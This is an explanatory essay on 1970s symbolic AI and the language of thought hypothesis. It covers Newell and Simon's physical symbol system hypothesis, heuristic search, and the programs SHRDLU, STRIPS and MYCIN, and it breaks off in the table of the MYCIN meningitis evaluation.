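# Symbolic AI in the 1970s and the Language of Thought

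## What symbolic AI and the language of thought are

Symbolic AI is artificial intelligence that stores structured symbols and transforms them with explicitly programmed operations. In the 1970s it was the main way of building intelligent programs. The language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived in 1975, holds that human thinking takes place in an inner system of representation with words, grammar and meaning. A small inference shows how close the two ideas are.

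Suppose a program holds two expressions in memory, "all whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale". It also has a rule that whenever memory contains expressions of the forms "all Xs are Ys" and "A is an X", it should write a new one, "A is a Y". The two stored expressions fit the rule, with "whale" for X, "mammal" for Y and "Moby Dick" for A, so the program writes "Moby Dick is a mammal". The program produces this sentence, which nobody typed in, without using a picture of a whale.

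Fodor claims that something similar happens in a person who draws the same conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes a mental word that denotes whales and another that denotes mammals, which can combine into a mental sentence. To believe that whales are mammals is to stand in the right psychological relation to that sentence. Someone who works out that Moby Dick is a mammal passes through a series of mental states, one for each sentence, and the earlier states cause the last. Philosophers call this inner language Mentalese. It need not be English, and it presumably has no sounds. Fodor argued for it on the grounds that the best psychological theories of the day already presupposed it.

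William of Ockham gave the first systematic treatment of mental language in the *Summa Logicae*, around 1323, but the idea then dropped out of philosophy for some centuries. Symbolic AI has a different ancestor in Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that reasoning "is but reckoning". The philosopher John Haugeland opens *Semantic engines* (1981), an introduction to the subject, with this remark.

### Symbols, expressions and formal operations

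A representation is anything that stands for something, such as a map, a photograph or a name. A symbol here is a physical pattern that can stand for something and can also occur as part of a larger expression. The pattern is a state of the memory circuits in a computer and, if Fodor is right, a neural event in a brain. An expression is a structure of symbols related to one another in definite ways, such as a sentence, a formula or a list.

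The word "whale" appears in both of the program's starting expressions. These are two tokens (particular occurrences) of one type (the repeatable pattern), and the inference rule applies only if the program treats them alike. Tokens of the same type need not look alike. Haugeland gives the example of fancy chess sets in which every pawn is a different figurine, but all are pawns because the rules allow them the same moves. Mentalese requires the same distinction, because two people who both believe that whales are mammals would each have their own token of the same type of mental sentence.

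Many AI researchers of the period wrote their programs in LISP, a language that John McCarthy designed in the late 1950s and whose name is short for "list processing". A LISP expression is a list in parentheses, and the items on a list can themselves be lists. Let the variable RULE hold the list (ALL WHALE MAMMAL) and let FACT hold (IS MOBY-DICK WHALE). This line then builds the conclusion:

`(LIST 'IS (CADR FACT) (CADDR RULE))`

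CADR picks out the second item of a list and CADDR the third, so the result is a new list, (IS MOBY-DICK MAMMAL). Before running the line, the program has to check that the last item of FACT and the middle item of RULE are tokens of the same type, which here is WHALE. The order of symbols also matters, so (LOVES JOHN MARY) and (LOVES MARY JOHN) are different expressions even though they contain the same three symbols.

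The constituents of an expression are the parts that have a meaning of their own. In "whales swim and eagles fly", for example, "whales swim" is a constituent, but "swim and eagles" is not. Mentalese is supposed to have constituents in the literal sense that whenever a mental sentence occurs in someone's head, its constituents occur there too, as parts of it. It is also supposed to be compositional, which means that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its constituents and on how they are combined.

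The line of LISP works the same way whatever WHALE means. Given (ALL GLORP BLICK) and (IS FRED GLORP), the program produces (IS FRED BLICK). An operation that depends on the shape and structure of expressions, and not their meaning, is a formal operation.

Haugeland uses games to explain formal systems. A formal system has tokens, a starting position and rules for moving. It is self-contained, so outside facts such as the weather or the price of the pieces make no difference to it. Every position is definite, and a player can always tell whether a move is legal by checking a finite number of things. Systems with all these properties are digital, so two of them can look nothing alike and still be the same game.

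Haugeland's example is peg solitaire, in which the player jumps one peg over a neighbour into an empty hole and removes the jumped peg. The same game can be played with thirty-three dominoes, each marked with a letter and a number, and two baskets marked "start" and "finish". Every domino begins in the start basket except D4, which begins in the finish basket. The player may move three consecutive dominoes, such as D2, D3 and D4, each to the opposite basket, if the middle one and one of its neighbours are in the start basket and the other neighbour is in the finish basket. Laid out by letter and number, the dominoes form the solitaire board. A domino in the start basket corresponds to a peg in its hole, so switching D2, D3 and D4 on the first move corresponds to jumping the peg at D2 over D3 into the empty hole at D4.

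This is why people could think of comparing a brain with a computer. If thinking is a formal process, it doesn't matter what the tokens are made of, and neurons and transistors might carry out the same process. But that is a large assumption. Haugeland himself warned that a digital simulation of something that is not digital works only when a fairly compact description captures the relationships that matter, and he doubted that anyone could simulate a laboratory rat full of unusual drugs. Whether human thought is more like the solitaire board or the rat is an empirical question that the definition of a formal system doesn't settle.

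Formal operations were also attractive as a model of reasoning because one rule can cover an unlimited number of expressions, since it applies to their structure. The school algebra rule that lets you cancel the same term from both sides of an equation works for equations nobody has written yet, and the whale rule works for any X, Y and A. Some rules also preserve truth, so if the starting expressions are true on a given interpretation, everything the rules add is true on it too. The machine applies the rules without using the meanings of the expressions, but its results still make sense. In Haugeland's words, if you "take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". Syntax here is the formal side of the expressions, and semantics is their meaning.

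That guarantee holds for logic and mathematics. Haugeland acknowledged that it does not extend to conversation, where a reply must also be relevant, polite and worth making, and where nobody could say what the rules should preserve instead of truth.

The symbols in (IS MOBY-DICK WHALE) belong to a higher level of description than the ones and zeros in the hardware. Other programs simulate the machine that a LISP program runs on, sometimes in several layers above the physical circuits. The same object is both a bit-shuffler at one level of description and a list-processor at another. The language of thought belongs at the higher kind of level, so a neuroscientist who finds only firing cells has not refuted Fodor, just as an engineer who finds only voltages has not shown that there is no list. For the same reason, looking at the cells will not easily confirm the hypothesis.

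### From 1956 to 1988

Histories usually date AI from a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. The date is a little arbitrary because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* points out, Alan Turing had written a chess program well before 1950 and carried out its instructions by hand, since there was no computer to run it. But the Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, also dates from 1955 and 1956. It proved 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Newell, Simon and Shaw went on to write the General Problem Solver, a program meant to work on many kinds of problems.

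Only some of symbolic AI was meant as a theory of the human mind. Most of the research in the 1960s took place at four universities, whose researchers disagreed about its aims and methods. At Carnegie Mellon, Newell and Simon studied how people solve problems and wrote programs that used the same techniques. McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford relied on formal logic, whether or not people reason that way. Researchers at Edinburgh also focused on logic, and their work contributed to the programming language Prolog. At MIT, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert doubted that any single principle, including logic, would cover vision and language, and their group built special solutions for particular problems.

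During the 1970s, researchers began to put much more knowledge of particular subjects into their programs. MYCIN, for example, diagnosed blood infections with about 450 rules. Fodor's *The Language of Thought* came out in 1975. A year later, Newell and Simon published their hypothesis that a physical symbol system, a machine that creates and changes expressions over time, has what general intelligence requires. Hubert Dreyfus criticized the field in *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, and in 1980 John Searle argued that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding them. Meanwhile, companies were starting to buy expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow task.

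This chronology ends with symbolic AI's rival, the neural network, which is the kind of system behind present-day chatbots. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes a number on. Training adjusts the strengths until the outputs are right, so nobody writes a rule about whales, and there may be no single place in the network where an expression about Moby Dick is stored.

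Neural networks were as old as AI, but interest in them revived strongly in the mid-1980s under the name of connectionism. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that both connectionism and the older kind of theory, which they called Classical, posit mental representations. They argued that only Classical theories are committed to a level of symbols, and so to a language of thought. Smolensky defended connectionism the same year in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. He described networks as massively parallel numerical systems whose variables stand for fine-grained features, below the level of the concepts people consciously use, so that no single unit means "whale".

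### What "GOFAI" covers

Haugeland nicknamed symbolic AI "GOFAI", short for "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. It was "old-fashioned" because younger scientists were turning elsewhere. In an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), Haugeland recalled that the approach had dominated AI, cognitive psychology and even linguistics for about a quarter of a century, and that by the mid-1980s many younger scientists were leaving it for connectionism.

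Writers differ on what the label "GOFAI" covers. Boden (2014), in *GOFAI*, a chapter in a handbook of AI, applies it to classical symbolic AI in general, and adds that it is a mistake to use "AI" as if it meant only this. Russell and Norvig (2003), in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their standard textbook, define GOFAI much more narrowly, as the view that a system reasoning logically from a set of facts and rules can capture all intelligent behaviour. It corresponds to the simplest logical agent in their book.

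The narrow definition of symbolic AI is convenient for defenders of AI. Russell and Norvig grant Dreyfus that logical rules cannot list every condition on which sensible behaviour depends. They reply that this counts against one way of programming computers, not against computers themselves, and suggest that Dreyfus's book would have caused less controversy if its title had named only logical, rule-based systems that do not learn. Their reply is fair as far as it goes, but a program that attaches a probability to (IS MOBY-DICK WHALE) falls outside the narrow definition and still stores symbols and transforms them by explicit operations. An objection to symbols as such therefore applies to this program, even though an objection to strict logical rules does not.

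Haugeland's own usage fits neither reading neatly. *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985) set aside expert systems, which many people would now give as the textbook case of GOFAI, because they made no claim to psychological principles. In a 1987 draft review, McCarthy complained about this and about the book's omission of mathematical logic as a way of representing what a machine knows about the world. The book that introduced the term therefore contained little about the logical agents with which Russell and Norvig later identified it. Haugeland was interested in a theory of people, on which intelligence comes from thinking about things reasonably, and thinking reasonably consists of automatic symbol manipulation inside the head. In a passage that McCarthy copied out of the book, Haugeland comes very close to Fodor. He writes that thinking is like talking in the abstract sense that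 both use a system of symbols with compositional structure, and that it does not follow that people think in English or in anything much like it.

McCarthy would not accept this description of the field. He saw AI as a branch of computer science, like linear programming. Its only working assumption is that computation can produce intelligent behaviour. He left the question of how far human intelligence is digital to psychologists and physiologists. Hormones, for example, might affect human decisions in an analog way. Someone who shares this view of AI can reject the language of thought and still program in LISP.

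## The physical symbol system hypothesis

McCarthy separated building intelligent programs from studying people, but Allen Newell and Herbert Simon treated the two as one empirical science. They presented its central hypothesis in their Turing Award lecture in October 1975. The printed version, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), compares the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease. Doctors who accepted germ theory knew what kind of cause to look for long before they knew much about germs. Newell and Simon likewise wanted to name the kind of system that has intelligence and leave the details to later research.

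### Designation, interpretation and five conditions

A physical symbol system has symbols, expressions, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Designation and interpretation connect the expressions to objects and processes.

An expression designates an object if a system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The object can be a thing in the outside world, a process or another expression. In the whale program, FACT designates the list (IS MOBY-DICK WHALE) because a machine that has FACT can read or change the list. A system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process the system can carry out. The line of LISP that built the conclusion about Moby Dick is itself a list, which the computer interprets when it runs the line.

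Newell and Simon add five conditions:

1. Any symbol can designate any expression. Nothing about WHALE limits what it can stand for.
2. For every process the machine is capable of, there is an expression that designates it.
3. The machine has processes for creating any expression and for changing any expression in any way.
4. Expressions are stable. They last until some process changes or deletes them.
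5. The number of expressions the system can hold is essentially unlimited.

These conditions exclude many systems, including thermostats. A thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature of the room, and the thermostat behaves accordingly, so the strip arguably designates that temperature. But the strip can't be reassigned to designate anything else, and the thermostat can't make new expressions out of it. A computer running LISP easily meets the conditions, if we ignore the limits of its memory.

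According to Newell and Simon, designation was the last ingredient of a symbol system to be developed. Logicians had learned to treat proof as manipulating meaningless tokens by rules, and Turing had shown that a machine could do this. In the mid-1940s engineers began to store programs in the same memory as data, but the data were still just strings of ones and zeros. Programs first worked with patterns that gave access to other patterns in 1956, with list processing. Colleagues kept asking Newell and Simon which list finally held the data, and found it strange that the lists held only symbols designating further structures.

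### The two halves of the hypothesis

The hypothesis is that the resources of a physical symbol system are both necessary and sufficient for what Newell and Simon call "general intelligent action". General intelligent action has the scope of human intelligence, meaning that in any real situation, the system can behave in a way that suits its own ends and the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

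Sufficiency means that any large enough physical symbol system could be organized to be generally intelligent. Necessity means that anything generally intelligent will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. Either could be true without the other. Programmers might be able to make a mind out of symbols even if human minds work some other way. Or human minds might use symbols but also need something that symbols alone don't provide.

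A program that fails is only weak evidence against the sufficiency claim, since a better program might succeed, but a single intelligent system without symbols would refute the necessity claim.

Newell and Simon based their case for sufficiency on twenty years of programs. Few performed at an expert level in 1975. The best-known exceptions were Arthur Samuel's checkers program and DENDRAL, which worked on problems in chemistry. Chess programs played like competent amateurs, while programs for vision, speech and robot movement were far below human performance. Newell and Simon wrote that no limit had yet become apparent, which was fair, but playing checkers is a much narrower task than acting intelligently in "any real situation".

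Newell and Simon argued that intelligence requires a physical symbol system, relying on evidence from psychology and on the lack of any rival theory of comparable detail. Experiments on people could show at most that people are symbol systems, but the hypothesis covers everything intelligent.

### Heuristic search

A symbol system could solve problems in many ways, so Newell and Simon added a second hypothesis, that it solves them by heuristic search, generating expressions and modifying them step by step until one is a solution.

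On this view, stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. The candidates belong to a problem space, a set of expressions that represent the possible situations, including the starting point and the goal. Newell and Simon used this to answer the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how you can look for something if you don't know what it is. You can have the test without having anything that passes it. Every chess player can recognize checkmate, for example, even though nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves.

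The trouble with generating and testing is that the number of candidates grows exponentially as the system looks further ahead, a problem called the combinatorial explosion. If every situation allows B moves and the system looks D turns ahead, there are B<sup>D</sup> possible lines of play. For example, if a chess player has 30 legal moves per turn and a program looks 10 turns ahead, counting both players' turns, there are 30<sup>10</sup>, or about 590 trillion, lines. At a million lines per second, the program would need almost nineteen years to choose one move, and looking two turns further would take 900 times as long.

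A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually, but not always, steers the search somewhere useful. If heuristics narrow the choice to three plausible moves per turn, the same search has 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, lines, and the program finishes in a fraction of a second. However, the best move may be among the 27 the program ignored. Heuristics also only delay the explosion, since even three moves per turn give about 3.5 billion lines at 20 turns deep.

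Newell and Simon's own programs depended on this kind of selectivity. The Logic Theorist typically searched a tree of about 50 branches for its harder proofs, where a search without heuristics would have faced a number of possibilities hundreds or thousands of digits long. Chess grandmasters likewise seldom consider more than a hundred branches, because they recognize patterns on the board that suggest moves. Newell and Simon put the number of these patterns at about 50,000. The amount of search is therefore no measure of intelligence, since a system with enough knowledge goes straight to the answer.

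They also thought that brute-force search had become a much less promising route to good chess. This was too pessimistic. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched well over a hundred million positions per second and also used a good deal of chess knowledge.

The General Problem Solver (GPS), from about 1957, used a heuristic called means-ends analysis. The program compared the current situation with the goal, found a difference, picked an operation relevant to it, applied the operation, and compared again. Newell and Simon illustrate the method with the equation 5X + 3 = 2X + 9, where the goal is an expression of the form "X = some number".

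- There is an unwanted 2X on the right. Subtracting it from both sides gives 3X + 3 = 9.
- There is an unwanted 3 on the left. Subtracting it gives 3X = 6.
- There is an unwanted coefficient on X. Dividing by it gives X = 2.

At each step only one operation fits the difference, so B is 1 and the tree is a single line. Most problems don't work this way. In logic, several operations may seem relevant to the same difference, and some don't lead to a solution, so the program still has to search.

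GPS was "general" in that its difference-reducing routine was separate from any particular task. But somebody had to supply the problem space and operations for each new task, and in 1975 Newell and Simon still saw how a system could construct these for itself as a frontier of research. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell increasingly focused on the limitations and inflexibility of these early programs, and spent the last decade of his life on a more general system, Soar.

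### Thinking aloud

Newell and Simon collected their psychological evidence in a long book, *Human Problem Solving* (1972). One of its tasks was a sum in disguise:

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
--------
  ROBERT
```

Each letter stands for a different digit. D is 5, and the solver has to find the rest. There are 9!, or 362,880, ways to assign the nine remaining digits to the nine remaining letters. Someone testing five a minute without a break would need about fifty days to try them all. Many people solve it in ten minutes or less, and the opening steps show how.

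The right-hand column is 5 + 5, so T = 0, with 1 to carry. The next column is then L + L + 1. Twice any number is even, so R is odd. In the second column from the left, O plus E gives O. This can happen only if E is 0 and nothing is carried in, or if E and a carry add up to ten. E can't be 0, because T is, so E = 9, with a carry into the column and another out of it. In the leftmost column, 5 + G + 1 = R, so R is bigger than 5. It is also odd, and 9 is taken, so R = 7 and G = 1.

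*Human Problem Solving*, a 1971 article by Simon and Newell that shares its title with their book and draws on the book's last chapter, reports that successful subjects find the digits for the letters in roughly the same order: T, then E and R, then A and L, then G, then the rest. Simon and Newell explain this order by a heuristic of working on the column with the fewest unknowns. Each new digit is then definite, so the solver can write it down instead of remembering it. This suits someone who does one thing at a time and can keep only about seven symbols in short-term memory.

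For finer detail, the experimenters asked subjects to think aloud. *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) reproduces the instructions. Subjects had to say whatever was on their minds, however trivial or indiscreet, and if they fell silent the experimenter would ask them to "please talk". The researchers taped the whole session, cut the transcript into short segments, each on one topic, and coded what the subject knew at each point. When subject S3 worked out that T is zero, they coded this as (EQ T 0), and they coded S3's remark "Which will mean that R has to be an odd number" as (ODD R).

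The researchers used the codes to draw a graph of S3's route through the problem space, with a node for each state of knowledge and a link for each operation. They then wrote production rules, if-then rules that fire when their conditions match what is in memory, to generate the same route. One rule is, in effect, to find a column containing a letter whose value is known and work on that column. Starting from D = 5, the rules give T = 0 from the right-hand column. They then check that 0 is allowed, search for another T without finding one, and move to the letter R, which the second column shows to be odd. S3's transcript follows much the same steps, including the search for another T.

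The match isn't perfect even over this short stretch. S3 worked through the second column twice, but the simplified rules Waterman and Newell print do so only once. The researchers needed extra rules to recognize that a step should be repeated. They had also built the rules from S3's own transcript, so a good match shows that a symbol system can reproduce what S3 did. It would be more impressive if the same rules predicted what S3 would do on a new problem.

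The common order of the letters is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the arithmetic leads any solver that avoids guessing towards something like that order. Simon and Newell knew this and observed that an adaptive system's behaviour is mostly evidence about its task.

Chess gives better evidence because the task doesn't force players to search the way they do. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that players follow one line of moves to a position they can judge, return to the starting position, and then follow another line. A program with plenty of memory does better by keeping a list of promising positions and always continuing from the best one. People don't do this in any of the tasks that Simon and Newell studied closely, and their limited short-term memory explains why.

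Simon and Newell concluded that serial search with a small short-term memory accounts for most of the behaviour observed in chess, logic and puzzles like DONALD + GERALD. They also reported their critics' complaint that these are only three tasks, all highly structured and symbolic to begin with. The critics also objected that the theory applies only once the solver has a problem space. Suppose 109 players enter a knockout tennis tournament, and you have to arrange the pairings to need the fewest matches. You could search an enormous space of possible pairings, or you could notice that every match eliminates exactly one player, so any arrangement takes 108 matches. All the intelligence here goes into finding the right representation of the problem, and Simon and Newell admitted that they had only fragmentary and conjectural answers about how people do that.

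More importantly for the hypothesis, they also admitted that the underlying system "might be almost anything" so long as it had the right speed, memory and one-at-a-time operation. If so, the experiments support heuristic search as a description of how people solve puzzles, but leave it fairly open whether the underlying system satisfies the five conditions.

### The charge of emptiness

In 1993 Vera and Simon defended symbol systems against the "situated action" school, whose members doubted that symbols play the dominant role in human intelligence. Vera and Simon counted even ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's neural network that steered a vehicle using camera images, as a symbol system. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994), in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, objected that this made the hypothesis too broad to be meaningful.

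If any pattern of ones and zeros counts as a symbol, then every general-purpose computer is a physical symbol system. Such a computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. So if intelligence is a physical process that a computer can imitate closely enough, some program will produce intelligent behaviour, and sufficiency follows without anyone having to write that program. Touretzky and Pomerleau thought that only a dualist or a mystic would deny it. Necessity follows just as easily, because all brains carry signals, and if signals are symbols, then every intelligent animal uses symbols.

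Newell and Simon can reply that they never meant just any pattern. They said in 1975 that their hypothesis went far beyond the universality of computers, and in their history of the idea, the ones and zeros on Turing's tape did not yet designate anything. Newell's *Physical symbol systems* (1980) adds that the definition gives "symbol" a meaning of its own, so it is a further hypothesis, which may be false, that the symbols people use every day fit the definition.

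In *The Hearts of Symbols*, Touretzky (1993) also insisted on structure. He discussed a program by Terry Regier that learned to recognize relations such as "above" in simple cartoons. The program outputs a 1 when one shape is above another. Touretzky held that it contains no symbols, because symbols combine into larger representations and this 1 doesn't combine with anything. A LISP program that holds (ABOVE CUP TABLE) can also build (BELIEVES MARY (ABOVE CUP TABLE)). Touretzky dismissed the appeal to universality as irrelevant to cognitive science because it ignores whether neurons could carry out the computation, and do it in time.

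This reply works better for necessity than for sufficiency. If symbols have to designate and combine, an intelligent system whose inner patterns did neither would refute the necessity claim. But a computer running LISP satisfies all five conditions and can also simulate a network of neurons numerically. If the simulation were intelligent, the computer would be an intelligent physical symbol system, even though its symbols designated only the numbers in the simulation and not things like whales or chess pieces. Nilsson (2007), in *The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis*, accepted that a symbol-manipulating computer can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy, and pointed out that describing the simulation in terms of symbols might be hopelessly cumbersome. The sufficiency claim has real content only if the symbols that produce the intelligent behavior must designate the things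 the problem is about. The definition doesn't include this requirement, although the symbols in GPS met it.

Nilsson, a veteran of symbolic AI, was largely sympathetic to the hypothesis. He rejected the charge that its symbols have no connection to the world, because Newell and Simon's definition of a symbol system includes designation. He granted that some intelligent systems need non-symbolic processing, mainly for perception and movement, but expected it to supplement symbols, not replace them. Neural networks have since also taken on language and reasoning, so his verdict now depends on whether those networks contain symbols in Newell and Simon's sense.

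## How the programs of the 1970s stored and used knowledge

Treating meningitis or following a conversation takes far more knowledge than solving the puzzle DONALD + GERALD, which requires only knowing how to add and carry. Researchers who wrote programs for such tasks in the 1970s had to decide how to store that knowledge. They tried logical formulas, procedures, if-then rules, networks and outlines of typical situations, and often combined several in one program.

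### SHRDLU

Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, written at MIT, converses in typed English about blocks, pyramids and a box on a table. A television screen shows the scene and a simulated robot arm that moves the objects. In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd (1973) explains why he kept the program's world so small. Understanding even a pronoun can take a lot of knowledge. When we read that two boys want to take some girls to the movies but "they" have no money, we know "they" are the boys because whoever invites pays. Winograd thought it would be foolish to try to give a program everything people know, but a program could have deep knowledge of a few blocks.

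SHRDLU describes the scene with LISP expressions such as (IS B1 BLOCK), (COLOR-OF B1 RED), (IS B2 PYRAMID) and (SUPPORT B1 B2). Together these mean that the pyramid B2 stands on the red block B1. It stores its knowledge of how to do things as procedures in a language called PLANNER.

Suppose someone types "pick up a red block which supports a pyramid". SHRDLU's parser finds a command with the verb "pick up" and a group of words describing an object. Another part of the program turns the description into a small program of its own, roughly like this:

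```
(GOAL (IS ?X BLOCK))
(GOAL (COLOR-OF ?X RED))
(GOAL (IS ?Y PYRAMID))
(GOAL (SUPPORT ?X ?Y))
```

?X and ?Y are variables. PLANNER works down the list, and when a goal fails it returns to the last choice it made and tries something else. If it first chooses a green block for ?X, the second goal fails, so it chooses another block. It eventually finds B1 for ?X and B2 for ?Y.

The arm can't lift B1 because the pyramid, B2, is on top of it. A procedure called CLEARTOP checks whether B1 supports anything, finds B2 and calls GET-RID-OF. GET-RID-OF calls PUTON, which looks for an empty space on the table and calls PUT. PUT calculates where the hand has to go and calls MOVEHAND. Once the pyramid is on the table, CLEARTOP checks B1 again, finds nothing on it and records that its top is clear. The arm then grasps B1 and raises it, and SHRDLU prints "OK".

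SHRDLU also keeps a record of which goal each action served, and uses it to answer questions. In Winograd's sample conversation, someone asks why the arm picked up a green pyramid, and then keeps asking why. SHRDLU answers that it picked up the pyramid to get rid of it, got rid of it to clear a red cube, and cleared the cube to put it on a large green one. This was part of building a stack, which it built "because you asked me to".

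Winograd put the most emphasis on how grammar, meaning and reasoning work together. For example, the command "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" is ambiguous. The parser first tries "the blue pyramid on the block" as the description of one object. SHRDLU immediately checks the scene and finds no such pyramid, so the parser takes "the blue pyramid" as the object and the rest as the place to put it.

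Winograd warned that a program can perform impressively because its author has chosen an easy enough task, and he was frank about SHRDLU's shortcomings. The program has almost no model of the person typing. If someone says that they dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke, "it" is probably the bottle. But if they have just asked where the toolbox is, "it" must be the table, since people don't mend Coke bottles with tools. A listener gets this right by working out what the speaker wants. SHRDLU comes closest to this when it checks whether the person could already answer their own question on a given reading. If so, it looks for another reading.

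### STRIPS

Winograd wrote in advance the procedure for clearing a block, whereas STRIPS puts together its own plans from a list of possible actions. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed STRIPS at the Stanford Research Institute for the robot Shakey. The program represents the world as a set of logical formulas (Fikes and Nilsson 1971). For example, ATR(a) means the robot is at place a, and AT(BOX2, c) means BOX2 is at place c.

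An operator describes an action. It has a precondition, which must hold before the robot can act, a delete list of formulas that may stop being true, and an add list of formulas that become true. Here are two operators from the paper:

| | goto(m, n) | push(k, m, n) |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Robot goes from m to n | Robot pushes object k from m to n |
| Precondition | ATR(m) | ATR(m) and AT(k, m) |
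| Delete list | ATR(m) | ATR(m), AT(k, m) |
| Add list | ATR(n) | ATR(n), AT(k, n) |

STRIPS uses the means-ends analysis of the General Problem Solver, with a theorem prover to find the differences between the current state and the goal. Suppose the robot is at a, BOX1 is at b and BOX2 is at c, and the goal is to have BOX2 at b. STRIPS tries to prove AT(BOX2, b) from the formulas it has, and fails. It then looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue, and finds push(BOX2, m, b).

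The precondition of this operator is that the robot and BOX2 are both at m. BOX2 is at c, so m has to be c, but the robot is somewhere else. STRIPS therefore takes ATR(c) as a new goal and finds that goto(a, c) would achieve it. The robot is already at a, so the plan is complete:

| Start | After goto(a, c) | After push(BOX2, c, b) |
|---|---|---|
| ATR(a) | ATR(c) | ATR(b) |
| AT(BOX1, b) | AT(BOX1, b) | AT(BOX1, b) |
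| AT(BOX2, c) | AT(BOX2, c) | AT(BOX2, b) |

BOX1 stays at b throughout, although neither operator mentions it. An earlier planner by Cordell Green needed special axioms stating that objects stay where they are when the robot moves, and might have to prove this again after every step. In *STRIPS*, a technical note with the same title as the later paper, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) propose instead that anything an operator doesn't mention stays the same. This was their way around what researchers already called the frame problem.

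Fikes and Nilsson tested STRIPS on three tasks in a simulation of four rooms and a corridor. STRIPS took 66 seconds to plan how to push three boxes together, 113 seconds to plan how to turn on a light, and 123 seconds to plan a route to another room. It spent most of that time proving theorems.

The light switch was too high for the robot to reach from the floor. STRIPS's solution was to go to a box, climb onto it, climb off it, push it to the switch, climb onto it again and turn on the light. The first climb is pointless. STRIPS tends to follow one line of search a long way before trying others, so it can find a plan that works but isn't the shortest. (The real robot couldn't climb boxes at all.)

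STRIPS was also limited to straight sequences of actions. It couldn't form a plan to keep pushing boxes until none were left, or to try another door if the first was locked. Fikes and Nilsson hoped to add loops and conditions, and to let the program save successful plans as new operators. They accepted that it would probably fail on a problem too far beyond its existing abilities, because there would be too many combinations to search.

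### MYCIN

STRIPS treats its formulas as simply true. Doctors often have to choose a treatment before they know which organism is causing an infection, so MYCIN, Edward Shortliffe's program for advising them, attaches a degree of certainty to what it concludes. Its knowledge consists mainly of production rules. There were 200 in the original version and almost 500 by 1978. One rule in Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, amounts to this:

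> If the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, conclude with certainty 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

"Gram-negative" is a result of a standard staining test, and the Enterobacteriaceae are a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. MYCIN stores the rule as a LISP list, with conditions such as (SAME CNTXT MORPH ROD). CNTXT stands for whichever organism MYCIN is considering, so MYCIN can apply the same rule to each one.

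MYCIN uses its rules by backward chaining. It starts with a question, looks for rules whose conclusions bear on it, and then tries to determine whether the conditions of those rules hold. Every consultation starts with the rule that if there is an organism that requires treatment, MYCIN should choose drugs.

To decide whether an organism requires treatment, MYCIN finds a rule that an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease. To decide whether the organism is significant, it finds another rule, that an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. MYCIN has no rule for working out where a sample came from, so it asks the doctor. It therefore asks only for information it needs to apply a rule. The doctor can type WHY to see the chain of reasoning behind a question.

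Certainty factors run from −1, for a hypothesis that the evidence has ruled out, to 1, for one that is definitely true. Suppose MYCIN has certainty 1.0 that an organism is Gram-negative, 0.8 that it is a rod and 0.6 that it is aerobic. MYCIN gives the conditions as a whole the lowest of these values, 0.6. It then multiplies this by the rule's own certainty, 0.8, so its conclusion that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae has a certainty of 0.48.

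When two rules support the same conclusion with positive certainties x and y, MYCIN combines them into a certainty of x + y(1 − x). For 0.6 and 0.5, this is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the second rule closes half the gap between 0.6 and 1. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total can never exceed 1. The formula treats the rules as separate pieces of evidence, so if both depend on the same symptom, MYCIN counts it twice.

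Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) also tested MYCIN unusually carefully in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. An earlier evaluation, on blood infections, had been hard to interpret because it was not blinded and the experts disagreed about the best treatments, so the researchers designed a blinded one.

A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose ten past cases of meningitis that were hard to diagnose. The cases had to include at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford then prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. Five of the eight were infectious-disease specialists on the faculty, and the others were a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The treatments the patients had actually received were used as a tenth set of prescriptions.

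Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, judged the prescriptions. They didn't know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge considered it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (out of 10) | Cases where a treatable organism went uncovered |
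|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
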